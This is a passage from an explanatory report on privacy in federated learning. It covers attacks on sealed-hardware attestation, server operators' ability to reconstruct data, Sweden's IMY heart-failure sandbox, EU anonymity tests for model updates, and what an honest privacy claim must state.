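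Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the secret that EPYC Milan processors use to sign attestation reports. Milan was the first generation to support SEV-SNP. They used a flaw in the chip's built-in start-up code, which AMD had disclosed in 2021, to run their own firmware on the chip's security processor. They then exploited missing write protection on the chip's fuses, which store permanent settings. The attack does not require opening the machine, and an administrator who can replace its firmware could carry it out and then sign a report for any program and any firmware version. Shen and Qin reported their findings to AMD in January and April 2026 and have published the code.

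Shen and Qin attacked a processor, not Google's system. But if phones accepted reports from that generation of chip, an operator with one extracted secret could impersonate the key service. Phones would receive the expected fingerprint and encrypt their text with a key the operator held. Phones can reject reports from Milan chips, but the list of acceptable hardware is usually part of the app, and the company that runs the server writes the app.

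*Confidential Federated Computations* argues that the privacy claims hold as long as either the chip maker's guarantees hold or the rest of the platform is uncompromised. This improves protection against an outside attacker, who has to defeat both. But if the adversary is the operator, who controls the rest of the platform, the claims depend entirely on the chip maker. Google's design also assumes that the manufacturer doesn't conspire with the operator, and it excludes physical attacks from its threat model, although data-centre staff have physical access to the machines.

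### Who reads the code

A phone checks that a policy is in the log, but it can't determine whether the program in the policy adds enough noise. Google signs its own policies, and if it published a bad one, phones would accept it and upload data until somebody noticed. The log would let outsiders discover such a policy but wouldn't prevent its use. The design would allow phones to require a second signature from an independent auditor, but the production system described in the 2025 revision of *Confidential Federated Computations* didn't use this option.

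An auditor has to rebuild the binaries, read the program that clips and adds noise, and check the privacy accounting, and still has to trust the Linux kernel and the machine-learning libraries underneath. An auditor also can't confirm that uploads expire on time, because the key service relies on the operator's clock to erase its keys after a set period, such as 30 days. Cheu and colleagues point out that an operator gains little by changing the clock. If the clock runs far behind, new keys look expired and phones won't upload. If it runs far ahead, the new keys aren't valid yet, and the service erases the old ones early. Google still describes the limit as best-effort.

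Google lets the author of a training program keep secret the code that processes each person's data before the clipping step. The privacy guarantee still holds, because differential privacy applies to whatever data a person contributes, including data that a secret function has rewritten. The published code must ensure that the function processes one person's data at a time and keeps nothing afterwards. If the function could process a thousand people's data together, it could replace all of it with a thousand copies of one person's, and noise that hides one contribution wouldn't hide a thousand.

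Side channels weaken this argument. A secret function could deliberately access memory in a pattern that encodes the data for an operator who is watching. Zhang and colleagues built such a channel in Privacy Sandbox, Google's project for advertising without third-party cookies, which also ran outsiders' functions in sealed hardware. The channel sent at least 497 kilobits per second, enough to transmit a person's typed text in a fraction of a second.

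The operator can also see which encrypted uploads each training round uses, though not what they contain. The stated guarantee already allows for this, but as a result it can't benefit from secret random selection. Daly and colleagues suggest shuffling the uploads verifiably, or fetching more than the program needs so that the operator can't tell which ones it used. Either would lower $\rho$ for the same noise.

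### Phones as auditors

In 2025, Takagi and Hasegawa of the Japanese company LY Corporation proposed that the phones themselves should check the server. They were concerned with a *forking attack*, in which the operator saves a copy of a sealed machine's state and runs two machines from it.

DP-FTRL is especially vulnerable. Suppose the noise for a round is −7 and the target's clipped update is +2. The operator gives one copy of the machine the target's update along with fake updates of zero, and that copy releases −5. The operator gives the other copy only the fake updates. If the saved state fixes the noise, the second copy releases −7, and subtracting this from −5 gives the target's update. Even if the second copy drew fresh noise, the results would reveal something about earlier rounds, because DP-FTRL reuses old noise.

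Google's key service blocks this with its record of progress. In the alternative design, a small module in sealed hardware produces a signed proof of its current state in each round, including who has taken part and what noise it has used. A random group of phones checks the proof, and the module adds up the updates only if the group approves it. The operator can't choose the group, so a forged proof would pass only if the group happened to be full of the operator's own fake phones. With suitable settings, the chance of that is about one in 100 million.

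This scheme keeps people's text on their phones and requires far less trusted code than Google's system, and if the sealing failed, it would expose updates instead of messages. But phones have to be online for each round, so the scheme still has the practical problems that the new Gboard system removed. It also needs a trusted directory to certify that fake clients make up no more than a fixed share of the total, a requirement that Bell-Clark and colleagues considered unrealistic for phones when they designed Willow. Its proof doesn't cover side channels either.

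### Proofs without special hardware

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone convince a verifier that they ran a computation correctly, without revealing the private inputs. In principle, a server could use one to prove that it clipped every update and added the right noise, and nobody would have to trust a chip maker.

The obstacle is the amount of computation required. Ge and colleagues report that proving a whole training run can take over 1,000 times as much computation as the training, even for a model of 10 million parameters, the size that Google's sealed system has reached. Narrower tasks take less. The method in *VDDP* (2025), which proves that noise in a distributed system is correct, produces its proofs between 50 and about 4 million times faster than an earlier scheme. For a restricted class of training problems, *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* shows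 that checking the privacy guarantee can take less computation than training the model.

Ge and colleagues propose having ordinary graphics processors do most of the computation while a sealed processor adds the noise and recomputes a random sample of the steps. This added 4.4% to 14.9% to the training time for language models, whereas running everything in the sealed processor made training eight to nine times slower. Random checks will miss rare cheating. In their tests, a trainer who manipulated fewer than 50 steps gained little or no accuracy, but the tests covered only a few kinds of attack.

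Their system and the proof schemes for whole training runs suit a company that already holds the data and wants to convince a regulator that its released model is private. They don't hide anything from the company, so a federation would have to combine them with secure aggregation or sealed hardware to protect clients from the server.

A company can also prove that it ran the computation correctly without proving that the privacy guarantee holds. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) points out that in a system called Confidential-DPproof, the company giving the proof also chooses the training data. It could include 100 copies of one person's record and then prove, truthfully, that it had added enough noise to hide one copy. One remedy is for each person to sign their own record, so the company can prove that every record belongs to a different person. Someone other than the company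 would then have to vouch for the signing keys, as with the key directory in secure aggregation.

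## What the missing guarantee means for law and public claims

Google's sealed Gboard system lets outsiders read the program that handles people's text. In many other federations, people have only a promise about where their data stays. The organisations that make this promise do not share the risk equally with the people who rely on it.

### Who bears the risk

A phone owner who reads that the training data never leaves the device will probably conclude that the company can't learn what they type, so they may leave the feature on or type something they would otherwise have kept to themselves. If the company runs plain FedAvg, its server can recover many of the words, and the owner can't find out whether it did.

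Often the hospital decides to join, not the patients. The risk is also uneven, because unusual records tend to be the first that can be recovered exactly. A patient with a rare condition is therefore probably more exposed than others, although every patient benefits equally from a better model.

Bank customers face a different harm. A training record for a model that detects money laundering may have a label marking the customer as suspicious. Anyone who recovers the record and its label learns of a suspicion that the customer may not know about and so can't challenge.

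An insider, an intruder or a state could abuse the server's position. An employee of a keyboard company who can link updates to accounts could look up an ex-partner's. An operator that considers updates harmless has less reason to encrypt or delete them, or to report their theft by an intruder. A government can't get messages from a company that never collected them, but it could ask for a person's stored updates or order the company to send an altered model to that person's phone.

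Researchers have demonstrated these attacks on federations they set up themselves. Two regulators' reports on federated learning, IMY's *Federerad maskininlärning mellan två vårdgivare* (2023) and the European Union TechDispatch of 2025, cite no case in which the server of a deployed system reconstructed people's data. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because an honest-but-curious server would work on copies of updates it was supposed to receive, and clients would notice nothing.

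### The Swedish heart-failure pilot

In autumn 2022, Sweden's privacy authority, IMY, ran its first regulatory sandbox, advising one project and then publishing its conclusions. The project came from two healthcare providers, Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital, with support from AI Sweden, the national centre for applied AI. The providers wanted to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

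Each provider would train a model on patient data such as sex, age and length of stay, then send the model's weights to a central server. The server would combine the two sets of weights and send the result back for more training. The providers used no real patient data during the pilot, so IMY was assessing a plan.

IMY first concluded that each provider could apparently train lawfully on its own patients' data. Sweden's Patient Data Act lets providers use patient data to improve the quality of care, and the country's healthcare act requires them to make such improvements. The background documents to the healthcare act date from the mid-1990s and describe quality work that doesn't include building AI tools, but after consulting the National Board of Health and Welfare, IMY read both laws as technology-neutral. The legal basis was a task in the public interest, so IMY's analysis didn't rely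 on patients' consent.

The second question was whether the training would disclose patients' data to the other provider. The providers told IMY that a local model might "remember" patients, so its weights could carry personal data to the server. IMY looked at what one provider could learn about the other's patients from the finished model and its own records. It considered membership inference and *model inversion*, which searches for inputs that make a model give a particular output. The providers estimated that an attack would require specialist knowledge, intent and a couple of weeks' work. IMY concluded that an attack would be laborious but possible, so the providers could be considered to disclose personal data to each other. It added that this might not be true of every form of federated learning.

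IMY's third question was whether such a disclosure would be lawful. Patient data is generally secret under Swedish law, and IMY did not assess whether any exception applied.

The model inversion attack is weaker than IMY's description suggests. The attacker varies a made-up patient's details until the model predicts readmission with near certainty, then concludes that this patient was probably in the training data. But a good model gives high scores to any high-risk patient, real or made-up.

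IMY's conclusion still holds, for a simpler reason that its report doesn't discuss. With only two providers, each can work out the other's weights. Suppose the server takes a plain average. If Region Halland sends 0.30 for some parameter and gets back 0.34, Sahlgrenska must have sent 0.38. Each provider can do this for every parameter in every round, so each sees as much as the server does. Secure aggregation wouldn't help, because the average itself reveals the other provider's weights.

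IMY did not analyse who would be legally responsible for the central server. It also left open how to inform patients and whether the training used more data than necessary.

### What happened afterwards

Valadi and colleagues write that, because of IMY's review, the project was not extended despite its potential to improve care. They describe the threat as gradient inversion, but IMY's report doesn't mention that attack. Johan Östman, a co-author of the paper, said in an article by AI Sweden that IMY had needed to give "a guiding negative answer". IMY's account is more positive. IMY forbade nothing, approved the local training in principle, and reported that the participants found the guidance useful for their further work.

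The collaboration continued in the LeakPro project, which builds on the pilot's conclusions and aims to measure how much training data a given model leaks, according to AI Sweden's *LeakPro enables collaboration around sensitive data* (2025). Both providers joined, and IMY is also involved. A 28-million-kronor successor, which AI Sweden says will run until November 2027, is meant to base privacy impact assessments on the results of real attacks. These tests can show that a model is unsafe, but a model that passes them may still be vulnerable to a stronger attack.

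Work on predicting readmissions also continued. Halmstad University's *AI model identifies heart failure patients at risk* (2025) describes a newer model intended to help staff find high-risk patients in time. This work continues a collaboration with Region Halland that published its first study in 2019, rather than the federated pilot.

A Swedish government inquiry took a more favourable view in June 2026. Its report, *En stärkt förmåga till modern datadelning* (Utredningen om integritetsfrämjande teknik i förvaltningen, 2026), recommends that public bodies use more privacy-enhancing technology, including federated learning, and concludes that existing law allows it. It estimates that better data sharing could be worth 30 to 80 billion kronor a year to Sweden, of which 10 to 40 billion depends on such technology.

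The inquiry leaves IMY's warning in place. It cites the 2023 report, says it is hard to rule out that a model retains personal data, and concludes that federated learning must be combined with other protections. It also stresses that using the technology creates no new legal right to share data.

The inquiry's priority is a shared government service for secure computation. Swedish secrecy law doesn't treat data as disclosed if encryption prevents the recipient from reading it, so public bodies can use secure computation even on secret records. A formal guarantee therefore has a direct legal benefit, although the guarantee from secure computation covers only the computation, not what the result reveals.

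### How regulators treat updates and models

Data protection law applies only to personal data, so it covers a model update only if the update counts as personal data. If it doesn't, the operator has no duty under that law to protect the update, limit its use or tell anyone that it exists.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, and AEPD, the Spanish data protection authority, warn in their TechDispatch that nobody should assume the data clients exchange is anonymous. They say the organisation responsible must decide case by case whether it is, when designing the system, based on whether someone could extract information about a person in the training data from what the clients send. They expect reconstruction to be difficult and to work for only a fraction of the data, but say that individuals should be "appropriately informed" of the risk.

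Keeping data on the device simplifies consent only if the consent request also explains what the model updates might reveal.

For trained models, the main test comes from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities. Under its Opinion 28/2024 (Swedish text, EDPB 2025), a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two risks are both insignificant: that someone extracts personal data about the people whose data trained the model, and that someone obtains such data by querying it, deliberately or not. The assessment must consider every means that the organisation or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, and the authority must examine the organisation's documentation.

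The opinion is about AI models in general, but it matters for updates because the server can turn each client's update into a local model. The TechDispatch recommends assessing these local models as well as the final one. A local model has learned from one client's data alone, so it may fail the test even if the final model passes.

According to a summary by LeakPro (2026), recent EU guidance and a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice mean that regulators should judge whether a person is identifiable from the recipient's point of view. Similarly, a differential privacy guarantee applies to a particular observer. The same update might be anonymous to a stranger but personal data to a server that also has device identifiers and the updates from every earlier round.

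The legal test for anonymity covers only attacks that someone is reasonably likely to carry out, whereas differential privacy covers all attacks. An update from a large image model late in training might therefore be legally anonymous without any formal guarantee. Conversely, a model could satisfy differential privacy with an epsilon too large to convince a regulator. The legal status of an update or model can also change as attacks improve.

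Calling updates "statistics" probably doesn't avoid the law either. In a case about software for custody disputes, IMY (2026) concluded that training an AI model probably doesn't count as a statistical purpose, so the special allowances for statistics wouldn't apply.

Britain's data protection regulator describes a practical check on anonymisation, the *motivated intruder* test, which the Swedish inquiry also recommends. A reasonably competent person without specialist skills tries to identify people in the data, using public sources such as the internet and libraries but not hacking. If they fail, the anonymisation counts as sufficient. This test suits a published dataset, but it would be falsely reassuring about a federated server, whose operator employs specialists, chose the model and the learning rate, and may hold hundreds of earlier updates. SPEAR would reconstruct photographs from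 a list of gradients that an ordinary member of the public could not interpret.

Britain's CDEI has also addressed federated learning directly, in a 2024 post on attacks against it, part of a series produced with NIST, the US standards agency. NIST's 2025 guidelines on evaluating differential privacy advise readers to look beyond epsilon, because a small epsilon means little if it protects the wrong unit, if the software has errors, or if the party that holds the raw data isn't trustworthy.

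### Two ways to get the decision wrong

An organisation can drop a useful project because it overestimates the danger, or approve an unsafe one because it is labelled "federated learning". Valadi and colleagues call these errors "over-fear" and "false reassurance", and argue that both do real harm.

Excessive fear of risk harms people who will never know it, such as heart-failure patients whom a better model would have flagged before they became ill again. Magnus Kjellberg, who leads Sahlgrenska's AI centre, told AI Sweden that the world "isn't simply divided into 'risky' and 'risk-free'", and that hospitals should weigh risks as they weigh benefits.

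False reassurance about privacy harms the people whose records were used. A hospital can restart a project it dropped, but it can't take back a leaked diagnosis, and a model update stored today stays exposed to future attacks. This is a reason to take more care when approving a project than when refusing one, but not to refuse every project, because delays also harm patients.

Fears about the Swedish pilot may not have been exaggerated. Valadi and colleagues' reassuring results come from image models, but the pilot planned to train on short tables of patient details. Small networks trained on tables are among the most vulnerable to attacks that recover training data exactly. IMY's report doesn't describe the network in enough detail to show whether those attacks would have worked. The providers could have tested this without risk by using made-up patient data.

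Organisations can also change the design rather than simply approve or refuse it. Adding more hospitals would stop any one of them from subtracting its own weights to find another's. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Differential Privacy and Homomorphic Encryption for Cardiovascular Disease* (Sharma, Pajula and colleagues, 2026) combines federated learning with noise and with encryption that allows computation on data without decrypting it. Such additions reduce accuracy or increase computing time, but they let a hospital say what protects its patients.

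### What an honest public claim must state

Marketing can omit regulators' cautions. In *EDPS Highlights Federated Learning as a Privacy Game-Changer*, Sherpa.ai, which sells a federated learning platform, described the TechDispatch as "an important endorsement" of a technology that is "fully compatible" with the principles of EU data protection law. But the TechDispatch states that its contents imply no policy position and that whether updates are personal data has to be decided case by case.

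"Your data never leaves your device" may be true and still tell people nothing about what the server can infer. An honest claim about privacy needs to state four things:

- **The adversary.** Does the protection hold against the company that runs the server, or only against people who receive the finished model? If it depends on the server following the rules, the claim should say so.
- **The unit protected.** This could be one record, everything on one phone, or one patient's whole history.
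- **The epsilon**, with its delta and the period it covers. Someone whose phone contributes to several models needs the total.
- **Who can check it.** A claim might rest on the company's word, an auditor's report, or code that outsiders can match to a public log.

If there is no epsilon, the claim should say that there is no proven limit.

Most people can't interpret an epsilon, so the claim should also translate it. Suppose a keyboard company trained a model without secure aggregation, added the noise on its own server, and reached the $\rho$ of 0.81 that Google reported for its Spanish model in 2022. An honest notice might read:

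> We receive changes to the model that your phone computes from what you type, and we could use them to work out some of your words. There is no proven limit on how much we could learn from them. For people who have only the finished model, even the best possible test of whether your phone took part would be wrong at least a quarter of the time. This guarantee covers one phone and one model, and you have to trust us to add the noise it depends on.

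The figure of a quarter assumes a test that makes both kinds of error equally often. The notice should link to the epsilon of 8.9 and delta of $10^{-10}$ for readers who want them.

Few companies would want to publish an account of what protects their users' data, but it would let people compare systems on that basis. The usual promise that data stays on the device doesn't allow this comparison. Judged by that promise, Google's newer Gboard system would look worse than the old one because it uploads encrypted text.
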